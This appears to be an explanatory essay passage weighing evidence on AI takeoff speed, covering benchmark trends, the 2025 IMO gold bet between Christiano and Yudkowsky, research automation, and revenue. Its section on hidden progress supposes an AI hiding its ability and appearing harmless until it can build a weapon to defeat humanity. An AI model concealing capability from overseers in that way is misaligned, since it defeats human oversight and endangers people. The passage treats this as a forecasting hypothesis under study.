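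Distinguishing a steeper trend line from a parallel one takes time. Scores on Anthropic's capability index had been rising by 13.6 points a year. If that rate doubled, they would move above the old trend line by an extra 1.1 points each month. Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the difference between two models would take roughly four months to be distinguishable from measurement error.

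Reasoning models steepened the trend on three of Epoch AI's four measures. After Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, Opus 4.7 scored close to the earlier trend, and scores up to July 2026 fit a line that shifted up once and kept the same slope.

Yudkowsky and Christiano both expect progress to accelerate, so a steeper slope alone does not favour Yudkowsky. They disagree about how much build-up there will be. A slope that rises a little with each generation of models would favour Christiano's account, while one that stays constant for years and then multiplies within weeks would favour Yudkowsky's.

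### Whether a jump appears outside one kind of test

An insight into general intelligence should improve abilities that have little in common, including some that nobody was training for. A jump on only one family of benchmarks is much more likely to come from training aimed at those benchmarks. Forecasters could choose a few unrelated tests before a jump, preferably new ones, and then check whether scores on all of them rise together.

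The evidence so far is mixed. Reasoning models sped up progress on several measures but not on WeirdML. Mythos Preview's lead also extended beyond a single test, but it was larger in exploiting software flaws than in general ability.

Revenue and research output are harder than test scores to raise by training for a test. But they also respond more slowly to new abilities, and revenue can grow because more people adopt abilities that AI already had. If both rose suddenly in several industries soon after a new model came out, that would be strong evidence of a general jump in ability. A rise in revenue alone would be weaker evidence, and the lack of an immediate rise would be little evidence against a jump.

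### Whether partial automation speeds up research

Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. In a reply reprinted in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky objects that "before" might mean a month or even an hour. He adds that a small change in the strength of a feedback loop can greatly change how it behaves. His example is the multiplication factor of a nuclear reaction, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. If the factor is 0.999, one neutron leads to about 1,000 in total before the reaction dies out. If it is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations and keeps rising.

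The essay questions whether the reactor comparison fits AI. Discoveries don't disappear the way neutrons are lost from a reactor, so any AI that can keep improving itself is already above the critical point in some sense. This objection is partly answered by the fact that good ideas become harder to find, which can make a feedback loop die out even if no discovery is ever lost.

The essay also argues that research can be divided. Interns in a laboratory may do much of the work while a brilliant professor solves a few problems that they can't, so an AI could do two-thirds of the work without being able to do all of it. Anyone who expects no build-up has to believe that AI will help a little, then provide no further gains as it improves, and finally become able to do everything.

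Estimates from 2026 of the gain in AI researchers' productivity range from 1.6-fold to fourfold, with a smaller effect on the overall pace of progress. These estimates are rough, but by then coding agents had been in use for more than a year without doing all the research. That counts against the idea that the mediocre stage lasts only days or weeks.

Steady growth in AI progress so far doesn't rule out an abrupt change later. In the reactor example, one neutron leads to ten in total if each neutron produces 0.9 new ones on average, and to 100 if each produces 0.99, so output grows even before the reaction runs away. It would be more informative to measure how the pace of research changes as AI takes over more of the work. If the pace rises to 1.5 times its old level, then to two and three times over several years, that would support Christiano's view that progress will be gradual. If it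 stays near 1.2 times while AI takes over more and more tasks, and then leaps, that would support Yudkowsky's view that progress will be sudden.

### Whether the gap between developers widens

A large insight that others can't easily reproduce should widen the gap between developers, while many small advances should keep it narrow. So far, leads among public models have been brief, and the gap has shown no lasting increase.

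Evidence from unreleased systems could change this assessment. Regular testing by outsiders would show whether a gap was opening between these systems and released ones before the public could see it.

The gap between the leading developer and its rivals is better evidence about whether one project could gain control than about how long takeoff will last. The gap can widen without a large jump, because a small lead can compound as a developer's AI speeds up its research. Takeoff could also be fast while the gap stays narrow, if several developers accelerate together.

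### The Olympiad forecast

In late 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a question on which their predictions would differ before takeoff was under way. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. About 8% of contestants receive gold medals, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of its later IMO result.

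*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records that Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI built before the contest would win gold within the contestants' time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he defined by a rule that usually picked the sixth. Yudkowsky made no separate forecast for that.

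If we take Yudkowsky's probability as exactly 16%, a gold medal would favour his view over Christiano's by 2 to 1. No gold medal would favour Christiano's by only 1.1 to 1, because both thought gold was unlikely.

Christiano also stated in advance how a gold medal would change his mind. His probability of a hard takeoff might rise from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Both changes would be somewhat smaller if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems. A rise from 30% to 50% implies that a gold medal is about 2.3 times as likely if there will be a hard takeoff as it is if there won't.

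#### What happened

The Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* stood at 45% days before the 2025 contest. In July, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reports that both scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the threshold for gold. The president of the IMO confirmed Google's score. OpenAI had three former medallists grade its model's answers and did not take part in the official assessment.

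A comment below Christiano's post says that the market resolved to "yes" and that he confirmed this. Neither model solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under his rule, so the smaller change of mind applies.

The mathematician Terence Tao warned against simple comparisons between AI systems and human contestants, because a team's results can change greatly if its members get more time, work together, or submit only the best of many attempts. He declined to comment on results whose methods the developers had not disclosed beforehand. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* accepts his objections but argues that they matter mainly for comparing one AI with another, since most students would score zero even with nearly all of these advantages.

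#### How much it bears on takeoff

The IMO medal is less informative than it seems because of the problems chosen. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The models solved five problems, all rated 25 or lower, but not the sixth, which was rated 50. Only one other IMO since 2000 had at least five problems rated 25 or lower. Google's Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 in May, so it could win the medal without solving anything harder.

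Epoch AI sees an advance in reliability, because each model had a single submission per problem and left no logical gaps in its five proofs. Computers can't check proofs written in ordinary language, so this reliability could matter in other fields where answers are hard to verify. OpenAI's researchers also said they had used general methods instead of building a system for the Olympiad. If that is right, the same methods should produce gains elsewhere, which would be better evidence of a general advance than the medal.

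The identical scores of OpenAI and Google are better evidence that neither company had a very large lead than that their models were equally capable. When five problems are within reach and the sixth is far harder, models of quite different strength will all score 35.

Christiano never thought the forecast tested his main arguments for gradual progress, which apply to crowded, valuable fields. Theorem proving had little economic importance, low past investment, and little trend to extrapolate. In a later comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, he added that his first guesses had been even lower. He had raised them after looking at past problems and medal thresholds, without any new AI results, so he regarded the early error as a mistake about mathematics contests. He also wrote that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he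 expected.

The outcome is evidence that AI progressed faster than Christiano expected, but weaker evidence that it progressed suddenly. Google's AI went from silver in 2024, with a score of 28, to gold in 2025 by solving one more problem, though the 2024 system was more specialised and had more time. Yudkowsky deserves the 2 to 1 credit on the forecast, but a single ratio of that size moves someone at even odds only to 67% confidence in his view.

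### If little is visible beforehand

Yudkowsky doesn't expect the period before a sudden takeoff to look dramatic. In a discussion of Christiano's essay that the two published, he describes the economy growing by about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. He thinks that ordinary shocks don't push world output off its trend for long, but that an AGI that could build its own advanced technology might depart from that trend altogether.

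According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, progress might stay hidden because regulators can keep useful systems such as self-driving cars off the market, or because an AI could conceal its ability. Suppose an AI's effective IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and it needs 800 to build a weapon that could defeat humanity. Its best plan might be to appear harmless for the year it takes to reach 800, so outsiders would see less progress than was happening.

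Some measures might rise smoothly even if progress is sudden, but Yudkowsky thinks they would be little help. OpenAI's GPT models mostly continued an existing trend on Penn Treebank, a test of how well a model predicts text, but nobody knew in advance at which score useful abilities would appear. He argues that only someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets would know where on the curve to expect the sudden changes.

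Christiano replies that Yudkowsky should then name a better measure on which they can both make predictions, and he is sceptical if nobody can supply one. He is willing to forecast gradual change in benchmarks, the jobs AI does and the money people pay for it.

If Yudkowsky and Christiano give the same probability to everything that happens before takeoff, every likelihood ratio is 1. Years of calm growth then neither support Yudkowsky's view, even though he predicted them, nor count against it. His case would have to rest on arguments about how intelligence works. But where Christiano gives visible intermediate effects a higher probability than Yudkowsky does, each effect that appears should move observers towards Christiano's view.

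The two views differ on some earlier events. In the comments on Christiano's post, Yudkowsky listed events he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than under his own. They included a four-year doubling of world output, ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, and $10 trillion spent on training one AI model. Christiano did not expect the last two either, at least not before people had faced the main risks from AI, but he was happy to bet on fast growth.

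A bet on sudden versus gradual progress is hard to settle fairly because Yudkowsky, if he is right, wins only when the end is very near. Christiano suggested paying him early if economic output grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. That would give observers at least one economic warning sign to agree on, but it would not cover a takeover that happened before output changed.

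### Whether progress since 2022 counts

AI systems have become much more capable since 2022, and businesses now pay for them on a large scale, but world output has not accelerated noticeably. People disagree about whether this record is evidence about takeoff speed.

Some who expect a slow takeoff argue that AI revenue can help distinguish it from a fast one. They expect general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. Suppose that under a fast takeoff, explosive growth would begin when revenue is somewhere between $10 million and $10 trillion a year, with each tenfold range equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion without explosive growth, a third of those possibilities are ruled out, which favours a slow takeoff by 1.5 to 1. At $100 billion, two-thirds are ruled out, and the ratio is 3 to 1.

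Critics reject the starting assumption because someone can expect a fast takeoff after AGI without having any opinion about how much earlier software will earn. Even decades ago, a reasonable person would have expected AI to take over some translation, an industry reportedly worth $60 billion a year. AI revenue passing $1 billion would therefore not have been surprising, and the evenly spread probabilities exaggerate how much evidence it provides.

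However, the critics' forecast of a fast takeoff implies some limit on what AI short of AGI will do, because if such AI transforms the economy first, the takeoff is slow whatever happens later. A critic could put that limit between $1 trillion and $10 trillion of revenue a year. Revenue below $1 trillion would then be almost no evidence for or against that view, and most of the evidence would come late. To be persuasive, the critic would need to explain why AI could earn $1 trillion but not $10 trillion.

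If today's language models are early versions of AGI, their gradual gains since 2022 are evidence about whether progress toward AGI will be sudden or gradual. But some critics expect AGI to need a different method that lets a system keep inventing new concepts and correcting its own mistakes without going astray. On that view, the earnings of language models are no better as evidence about takeoff than the earnings of pocket calculators were.

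Yudkowsky expected AI to go quickly from seeming like a "village idiot" to seeming like Einstein, and he has acknowledged that he was wrong about how long this would take. This counts against his earlier picture of progress around human level, but he doesn't think it shows how fast AI will improve above that level.

Another objection is that takeoff, at least in Christiano's sense, has not begun, because neither of the doublings in his test has happened. Others answer that takeoff has started unevenly, because AI already beats most people at some tasks and speeds up programming and mathematics but fails at other things.

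If takeoff has started, the lack of economic acceleration fits poorly with Christiano's prediction. He expected the strongest AI to arrive in a world that weaker AI had already changed greatly, perhaps with output growing by 50% a year. The closer powerful AI is, the less time remains for those changes. If output grows by 3% in the first year of a four-year period, it must grow by about 25% in each of the other three years to double by the end. If it grows by 3% in each of the first two years, it must grow by about 37% in each of the last two. If it grows by 3% in each of the first three, it must grow by about 83% in the last.

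Today's ordinary growth is therefore evidence for a fast takeoff mainly if explosive growth is only a few years away. If explosive growth is decades away, there is still plenty of time for a slow takeoff, and both sides would expect growth to be ordinary today.
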